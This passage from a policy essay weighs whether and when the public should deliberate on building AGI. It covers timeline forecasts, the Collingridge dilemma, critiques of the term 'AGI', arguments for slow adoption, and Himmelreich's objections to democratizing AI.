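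Accepting a figure of 10% over three years doesn't require much trust in the companies. Redwood Research's post gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of being right, mainly because AI would have to improve far faster than past trends suggest. Its author still thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years.

The example assumes that developers would obey the public's decision. If the chance of that were only one in ten, L would have to be ten times larger to justify an early start. The example also ignores the possibility that an early decision would be a bad one. A premature ban on a machine that could cure diseases might cost far more than $50 million. The arithmetic therefore supports starting to deliberate now more strongly than it supports making a binding decision now, because people who start deliberating can still conclude that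 they don't know enough to decide.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of knowing enough in time is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge. He observed in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can control it easily but don't yet understand what it will do. By the time they understand it, industries, jobs and habits depend on it, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could have kept cars off its streets with a by-law, but hardly anyone foresaw the suburbs and smog they would bring. By 1960 everyone could see these effects, but millions of people needed a car to get to work.

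Amodei thinks AI companies and legislators faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic believed that future models might help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a law written at that stage would impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules, which are much easier to change than a statute. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of compliance work.

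Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could learn enough to write better laws later. By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks clear enough for binding rules. He proposed mandatory testing by outside parties and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worried that policymakers' first steps were already "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

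This is a good reason to be careful with detailed safety rules, but it applies less to the decision whether to build AGI. Legislators can't write a sensible test for biological risk unless they know how a model might help someone make a weapon. To rule that nobody may build AGI without their consent, they mainly need to know that its effects would be very large and hard to undo, though they would need to learn much more before giving that consent. Anthropic and its rivals kept building more capable models, without waiting to know more, throughout the years in which Amodei thought it too early for binding rules.

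In 2023, OpenAI proposed a way around the dilemma. If developers release gradually more powerful systems, people can try them, find out what goes wrong and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This helps people understand the technology, but it also makes them depend on it. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A government that wanted to restrict OpenAI would now have to answer to many of those users, as well as to employers and investors.

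The dilemma is also a reason to prefer reversible decisions. A legislature that refuses permission for AGI this year can grant it next year, but it may not be able to withdraw permission once it has granted it. Refusal has permanent harms too, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. If AGI would speed up medicine as much as its developers hope, some people would die during any delay who might otherwise have lived.

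According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that governments that rush to legislate before they understand a technology will almost certainly get it wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. That may be sound advice for a technology that takes decades to mature, but in the same interview he predicted AGI in two to three years. If legislators need that long to understand it, following his advice would leave them no time to act before it arrives.

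### How far to trust the forecasts

Developers know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they also profit when people believe that AGI is near. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's worries may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies "astronomical valuations" for companies that have yet to show they can reliably support themselves. He also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, which he thinks is always soon enough to attract investment but distant enough to put off accountability.

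A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has a financial interest in it, though that interest is a good reason to check the forecast against results. The pattern of predicted dates steadily receding also fits the 1960s better than the 2020s. In early 2024, developers were predicting AGI in two to five years. Hassabis's estimate has since become shorter, although Anthropic's has moved later.

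Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026 he checked 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that someone who heard them promise a development in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

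The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would need until about 2054 to solve an open problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

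Company leaders do worse in other records. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as missed. These included Musk's prediction for 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, so its sample is tiny and probably contains more than its share of rash ones. The "missed" label also doesn't show how late a prediction was. Amodei had expected AI to reach the 90% mark by September 2025, and in June 2026 he reported that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That error is roughly the size Todd describes.

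Todd may be too critical of the other forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for several tests with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on most of the other tests, but they underestimated AI's performance on a set of computer security challenges by 20 percentage points. People seem to be reasonably good at predicting AI progress a year ahead and much worse over longer periods, which makes it difficult to plan a three-year public process.

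Many experts still expect slower progress than the developers do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in the industry and skilled forecasters, found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell "far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Its members have since moved towards the developers' view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

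None of these exercises tests a forecast of AGI itself. They mostly cover test scores and company revenue, which can rise quickly while much of working life stays the same. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

A rough correction is still possible. Todd's rule multiplies the time a company leader forecasts by one to three. If the rule also holds over longer periods, which nobody has shown, Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, and AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2035. Even the latest date leaves time for only three consecutive processes of the length in the example. The urgency argument therefore holds even if developers are wrong about the year, as long as AGI within about a decade is a serious possibility, as it is on the evidence so far.

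### Urgency as a reason to leave the public out

A short deadline can also become an excuse for not asking the public. O'Sullivan describes, and rejects, the argument that if extinction is at stake, "public deliberation becomes a luxury we cannot afford". Each company warns that a less careful rival will build AGI first, so it treats its own speed as a form of safety. He thinks this leaves decisions to the few people who already build the technology and present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians.

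O'Sullivan also worries that repeated forecasts make AGI seem inevitable and may help to bring it about. If investors hear that AGI is near, they pay for larger data centres. Researchers go where the money and prestige are, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. People who assume that AGI is coming also stop asking whether anyone should build it. Still, a forecast of AGI can only partly fulfil itself, because belief can't make a machine work if the methods are wrong.

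Lazar and Pascal run this risk too, because they repeat the developers' dates to argue for acting now. They try to avoid it by insisting that AGI is a choice. Every such forecast assumes that companies will have the money and permission to continue, and it would help to say so. Hassabis's prediction of AGI in two to three years is therefore no evidence that governments couldn't stop the companies.

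In September 2026, Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing development would allow more time for public deliberation. But in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In the same essay, he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern AI. These views are consistent if the public may choose how companies build AI but not whether they build it. Karpf objects that the head of a company that is winning the race shouldn't set the race's pace.

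A statement by economists illustrates how easily urgent appeals can leave out the public unintentionally. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it was released on 13 July. They warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Anton Korinek, an organiser who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years". He added that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which restates the Collingridge dilemma. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

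The statement calls on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act. Landemore, a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, agrees with its warning but complains that it mentions society only as a beneficiary, not as a participant. This criticism is slightly harsh, since the statement is only four sentences long and is about economics, and many policymakers in a democracy answer to voters. But the signatories wanted new institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", and people may well disagree about what that direction is. For example, a lorry driver and an economist who both want AI to complement humans could disagree about whether it should drive lorries.

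Landemore's own proposal also shows how a short deadline limits the public's options. If the world had a few years, she would hold face-to-face deliberations in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. Because it may not have that long, she wants to begin with an online consultation that could produce draft principles within months, and to add slower deliberation if time allows. This is sensible if AGI is very close, since a three-year process would probably finish too late. But she thinks only the big AI platforms could reach enough people quickly enough. OpenAI, Google and Meta would therefore be running a consultation about their own technology, and Landemore accepts that the first draft would have only limited legitimacy.

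## The reply that AGI is too distant to deserve attention now

Lazar and Pascal expected many readers to find their fears about AGI remote. They conceded in early 2024 that existing AI systems raised "many more pressing concerns", including discrimination, scams and mass surveillance, and that most of AI's problems came from its failings rather than its power. They still wanted a debate about AGI because its developers expected to build it soon.

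People who call public debate about AGI premature may mean several things. Some think AGI is decades away, or that today's methods will never produce it. Some accept that it may be close but think the people AI already harms deserve public attention more. Others object to the term "AGI", which they consider too vague to debate and useful mainly to AI companies. Others expect even very capable AI to change society slowly, which would leave time to respond. Some fear that if the public decides early, it won't know enough to decide well. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and they have very different consequences for public deliberation.

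### How distant AGI looks

In 2023, AI researchers typically did expect AGI to take decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them that autumn for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecasts put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 50% by 2047, but also at 10% by 2027.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted the methods being used to pursue AGI as well as the predictions of when it would arrive. He told TIME in February 2024 that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not lead to AGI because they couldn't really reason and couldn't plan anything beyond what they had been trained on.

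Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagined a developer who could use any learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as they liked. They proved that even this developer would have no practical way to find a program that behaves roughly as people do, because the computing time required soon exceeds anything available as situations grow more complex. But the proof covers every pattern of behaviour the examples might contain, including exceptionally hard ones to learn. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that human behaviour is one particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn.

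By late 2026, AI had produced results that are hard to reconcile with LeCun's diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI in October, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. The models can't have memorised these results, because nobody had found them before.

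LeCun could reply that today's systems are no longer just language models, since developers also train them by trial and error to reason at length. That might defend his point about the methods of early 2024, but it wouldn't make AGI any more distant.

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), giving AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced work at least as good as the paid professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

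Neither achievement proves that AI is general. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, so a computer can mark a model's attempts, and few jobs offer such clear feedback. The freelance projects are more varied, and people judge the results, but the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or joining a team. The best system still fails at nearly three projects in five. But these failures don't show that AI falls short of the median human, because most people couldn't produce an architect's drawings either.

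In the past, AI researchers have thought they were closer to AGI than they were. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. For decades afterwards, researchers assumed that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could automate many kinds of complex work. Language models can now arguably pass that test, but in the spring of 2025 they still did much less of this work than researchers had expected.

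*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Researchers gave frontier agents the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The unpublished papers' own authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. Kapoor's team wrote in its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the agents proposed some directions the reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them on poor evidence.

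Two papers are a tiny sample, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, knowing which idea to pursue is a cognitive skill, and a system without it would fail Lazar and Pascal's definition if the median human has it. It is uncertain whether the median human does, because the median human can't do AI research either.

These are good reasons to doubt that AGI has arrived or that anyone knows when it will, but not to be confident that it is decades away. Even the 2023 forecasts were a weak reason to delay deliberation, because a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2027 was enough to justify the modest effort of starting early.

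### Present harms and scarce attention

O'Sullivan would rather talk about Amazon's warehouse workers, whose handheld devices set their routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically dismiss those who fall behind. He also describes the hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and violence so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. Governments could protect both groups now without first resolving questions about AGI. O'Sullivan thinks that talk of superintelligence makes such measures seem quaint, since there is little point in reorganising a workplace if work is about to disappear.

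In 2023, the editors of *Nature* similarly urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, but it also thought that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

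Experiments can partly show whether talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with preregistered hypotheses and a total of 10,800 participants recruited online. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans that June.

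One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

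The headlines about human survival made people slightly more worried about existential harm. Ratings of AI's ability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and did not change reliably in the third.

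One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants consistently thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

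This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, but it doesn't show that institutions can act on both. Five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, and survey participants can rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. A parliament that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on warehouse surveillance. Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

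As evidence, O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme, hypothetical risks. These examples show that governments took an interest in future dangers, but not that the same governments would otherwise have protected warehouse workers, whose employers had reasons to resist regulation long before anyone in government talked about AGI.

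Present harms may also be the easiest way to interest people in the longer-term questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long. It attributes this to people avoiding the subject of death, underestimating exponential growth and failing to connect the danger to their own lives. Message tests on 1,063 people confirmed that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they were studying what moves people, which may differ from what deserves attention. But a citizens' panel could begin with the job losses its members already fear, then ask whether anyone should build a machine that can do most jobs.

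The article on the UN compact adds that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms covers what AI may do to poorer countries. If so, experts in rich countries shouldn't decide alone which harms are urgent. Because attention is limited, there is reason to debate which issues come first, and the people affected could reasonably take part. O'Sullivan would include AGI among those issues, since he counts "even the pursuit of AGI itself" as a choice that citizens, not engineers, should make.

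### The trouble with the term

The linguist Emily Bender doubts that there is anything definite to debate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the broader term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a funding proposal, where they needed a label to unite their diverse projects. People now apply it to systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text and match photos of faces. In Bender's view, the shared name is part of a sales pitch, because it suggests that one technology can do all these things.

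Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case to other researchers in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the same word assume they share a goal. Vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute. Definitions disguise choices about values as technical matters. Researchers adopt goals because of money, fashion or luck. Developers who promise a machine that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. They also leave out many of the communities and academic disciplines that understand the work the machine is supposed to do.

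The vagueness can hide large differences in what people mean by AGI. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public charter mentions no such figure, so citizens who debated AGI on the basis of the charter would have been discussing something quite different from what the companies had written into their contract.

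Blili-Hamelin and Graziul's group credits Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt at a better definition of AGI. But the group thinks the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that people will project their hopes and fears onto any definition. It would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals. If the field must have one overarching goal, the group suggests benefiting human beings.

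In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the problem to the concept of intelligence, which they compare to health and well-being. Calling behaviour intelligent both describes and approves of it, so people with different values may disagree about whether it is intelligent even with the same evidence. The tests that technologists propose for advanced AI illustrate this. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman suggested asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending one into an average American home to make coffee.

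*Unsocial Intelligence* calls for democratic ways of deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth imagining. It warns that if large companies alone promote a vision of AGI, their power will determine whose values prevail, whether or not they have a right to decide. The 2025 paper argues that users, data workers and people affected by AI should help choose research goals, because disagreements about AGI are partly disagreements about what kind of society people want.

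Vagueness needn't prevent a public decision either. The 2025 paper uses privacy as an example of a concept whose meaning people will always dispute, and cites scholars who think the dispute is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Legislatures have still passed privacy laws, largely by regulating particular acts such as sharing medical records. An assembly could likewise discuss a system that can do most office jobs, or one that can design its own successor, and leave the word "AGI" out of its recommendations.

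Critics can fairly suspect that talk of AGI serves the companies when it treats AGI as inevitable and its developers as the only people fit to manage it. But if critics refuse to discuss AGI, they leave the companies to discuss it without them. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, thinks the political left has made this mistake. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam is not a neutral source, since his employer benefits when people take AGI seriously. Even so, a company has little to gain from a debate about whether it should be allowed to keep developing AGI.

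### Time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call it a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. Before a new method makes much difference, it has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that these later stages will go quickly.

For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors in old buildings. The benefits came after they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

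Safety concerns also slow progress. DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, because mistakes on a public road can kill people. Many organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so each may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

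The labour market has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. This is evidence for slow adoption, but it doesn't rule out a faster change later, because employers have had little time to respond to agents that can complete two in five freelance projects.

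In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. By November 2026 their emphasis had changed, and they wrote with Bommasani that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

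Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI might discover drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether regulators could shorten this delay by working differently, and whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. The speed of adoption is therefore partly a public choice, and people could deliberate about which delays protect them and which only keep useful treatments from patients.

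Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to the argument. They left military AI out of their 2025 essay, and in the later one they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems.

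Slow adoption also gives people more time to decide how to use AGI than to decide whether it should exist. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. If that gap persists, anyone might be able to download an equivalent by the time a government has seen AGI's effects and decided to refuse it. They take the small gap as a reason not to rely on restricting AI at all. Someone who wants the public to have a real choice about AGI could equally take it as a reason to consult people early.

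Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on principle, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are especially wary of measures that respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies for what others might do with their products, and bypass the normal process of government. A presidential order banning AGI would probably do all three. A law passed after long public debate would at least respect the normal process, and the debate might persuade some people who now find the grounds for restriction unreasonable.

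### Deciding in ignorance

Legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens argue, much as Collingridge did, that people can't establish AI's risks before it is in use, so trying to control those risks in advance suits AI poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, comparing forecasters of advanced AI to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

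Experts can't supply reliable odds of an AI catastrophe either, because they have no record of past ones and no accepted model of how one would happen. Insurers can price policies from past car accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the cards in the deck. Without a similar basis, estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. Marchant and Stevens, like Narayanan and Kapoor, are writing about regulators, but a public that knows less would find the odds at least as hard to judge.

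People can also change their minds once they see what a technology does. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was against God's will. In another poll in 1978, the year of the first such birth, most said they would use the technique if they were married and couldn't have children. A permanent ban in 1969 might have been democratic at the time, but millions of people would later have wanted it lifted.

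These are serious objections to deciding everything about AGI in advance. But some questions depend mainly on what people value, and people can begin to answer those now.

| Question | What people can decide early | What they will have to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| What is AGI for? | Whether they want a general substitute for workers, or systems for chosen purposes such as medical research | Which uses work, and what they cost |
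| How much risk is acceptable? | How large a chance of catastrophe they would tolerate, and for what benefits | How dangerous a particular system is |
| Who decides? | Which body may approve, delay or refuse AGI, and who chooses its members | Whether that body does the job well |
| What must developers do? | Whether they need permission before they build | Which tests and safeguards work |

People can set a limit on risk before anyone has measured the danger. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question (Narayanan and Kapoor use this example for another purpose). Governments could have agreed beforehand what odds of impact would justify a mission to deflect an asteroid.

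The risk from AI is harder to estimate than the risk of an asteroid strike, because no telescope can measure it. People might agree to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and then find that nobody can say whether a system meets that limit. The most useful early decision may therefore be whether developers must show that a system is safe enough before they build it, or objectors must show that it is too dangerous. The public can make that choice without knowing the odds, and the choice matters most while the odds are unknown.

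Early answers about purpose deserve less confidence. Someone who in 2026 opposes automating most jobs may feel differently after learning what income she would have without a job. A legislature could allow for this by setting a date to review its decision, or by asking another panel when better evidence is available. Deliberation can also inform people, which is part of its purpose.

### Where this leaves public deliberation

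The confident forecast that AGI is decades away is out of date, and so is the claim that AI systems can't reason beyond their training. AGI could still take decades, but a government can no longer plan on it taking that long.

The concern for present harms and the critique of the term "AGI" mostly change what people would deliberate about. O'Sullivan wants citizens to control surveillance and automation as well as decide about AGI, and both papers on the concept of AGI argue that more people should help choose what researchers build. The case for slow adoption shifts the focus to institutions and resilience. It is a stronger argument against an early ban than against an early debate, and it offers little reassurance about attackers or about a model that nobody can withdraw.

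Only one of these objections, that the public knows too little, counts directly against letting the public decide. Waiting for more evidence would partly answer it, and so would giving people time to study existing evidence. Neither would satisfy a critic who thinks most citizens would judge badly however much they learned.

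## The case against wider public participation

Some critics accept that AI matters enormously but oppose consulting the public on its direction. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes new ways of involving citizens in decisions about AI, such as consultations and panels, and would leave those decisions to elected legislatures and the agencies that answer to them. Other critics fear that majorities will override minorities, that most people can't judge the technical questions, or that patients will die during the time deliberation takes. Those fears apply to a vote in parliament as much as to a citizens' assembly.

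### Himmelreich's five objections

Many writers on AI ethics want more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects this on five grounds. He published the paper ten months before ChatGPT appeared, in response to calls from people worried about injustices such as discriminatory hiring software. How well his objections apply to AGI is therefore a separate question.

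Himmelreich's most basic objection is that AI does not itself create a demand for democratic legitimation. A state needs its citizens' authority before it can imprison them, but a chess club can change its rules without a public vote. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) report in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that Himmelreich gives three conditions, any one of which would create the demand, including coercion and a pervasive impact on people's lives. He thinks AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already has the relevant power. On this view, if a welfare office uses software to look for fraud, citizens should hold the office to account and don't need a separate say over the software.

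Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks couldn't exist without their algorithms, so their impact comes from the AI. This reply fits AGI even better, because OpenAI is an AI developer rather than a public office that uses software, and a machine that could do most jobs would affect nearly everyone. Building AGI therefore seems to need democratic legitimation by Himmelreich's own test. But the test would probably have required it for the web too, so it doesn't give Lazar and Pascal the distinction they need between AGI and inventions nobody voted on.

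Himmelreich also thinks new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions, since parliaments, regulators and courts can already govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a law settles only what it forbids or explicitly allows. A parliament that requires companies to watermark AI-generated text has not decided that employers may replace their translators. That is true, but the parliament could pass another law to settle that question.

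A better argument for wider participation is that existing institutions may represent people badly. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, cites research finding that American policy favours industry and the highest earners over the working and middle classes. But organised interests can also capture new forums, as *The urban right to AI* (2026) concedes even though it defends residents' power over AI in public spaces. Old and new institutions can also work together. Lin describes a San Francisco ordinance in which the elected legislature banned police use of facial recognition and gave residents a larger role by calling for "meaningful public input" before the city acquired surveillance technology.

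A more practical objection is that participation takes time, money and social connections, and the people whom AI treats worst often have little of these. Himmelreich says this "taints the democratic process". Wielinga and Buijsman share the worry and cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who likens asking excluded people to repair the institutions that excluded them to expecting wheelchair users to become architects. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and ask them to help govern AI rather than design it, because design takes more work and may mainly benefit the system's owners.

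The problem is more serious for some forms of participation than others. An open call for comments favours people with free time and strong opinions. A citizens' assembly that draws its members by lot and pays them is much less skewed, though a single parent may still decline to join. The total expense is a weak objection for AGI. *The urban right to AI* points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes spending more where an AI system carries more risk. On that principle, the decision whether to build AGI would justify one of the largest consultation budgets.

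Himmelreich also calls broad participation morally myopic, and expects it to create "popular oversights" and moral problems of its own. An American assembly on AGI, for example, might think carefully about American jobs and forget Kenyan ones. But company boards and regulators overlook people too. Lin argues that a group whose members think differently has a good chance of noticing risks that technology companies' own ethical principles omit. The objection counts against participation only if the public would overlook more than whoever decides in its place.

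Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. If most voters are content with a biased hiring tool, they can vote to keep it. Lin replies that Himmelreich thinks of democracy mainly as competitive elections or adding up preferences. Members of an assembly who have to explain themselves to one another might reach fairer conclusions.

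Wielinga and Buijsman add that being heard matters even when it doesn't change the result. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that this may instead be because people found out by experimenting that the division was already as good as they could get.

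Whichever explanation is right, the objection that participation is the wrong remedy does little to weaken the case for a public decision on AGI. Lazar and Pascal think that decision belongs to the public, whether or not the public decides well, and they don't propose it as a way to fix biased software.

### Better administration instead

Himmelreich would improve "the democratic quality of the administrative and executive elements" of collective decision-making rather than leave AI to the companies. Officials do much of the work of governing a technology. They interpret statutes, inspect companies and rule on individual cases, usually with little public attention. An AI regulator could become more democratic without taking up citizens' free time if it published the evidence for each ruling, replied in writing to objections and defended its record before a parliamentary committee.

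Public administration could certainly improve. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a study of Dutch municipalities where civil servants could introduce algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. But an agency can improve its procedures and still ignore what the public tells it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public bodies have become very good at documenting what communities tell them about AI, and that they use it to inform their decisions without letting it constrain them. Himmelreich's reform would therefore need duties that a court could enforce, such as refusing a licence to a developer that has not shown its model is safe.

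Even a well-run agency can't decide whether anyone should build AGI unless a legislature has given it the power to refuse permission. Some supporters of participation agree that questions this large belong to legislatures. *Power to the People?* (2022), a broadly favourable account of participation in AI development, warns that participation is not the best mechanism for decisions that democratic institutions and laws should settle, and that matters of significant public concern may need stronger legitimacy.

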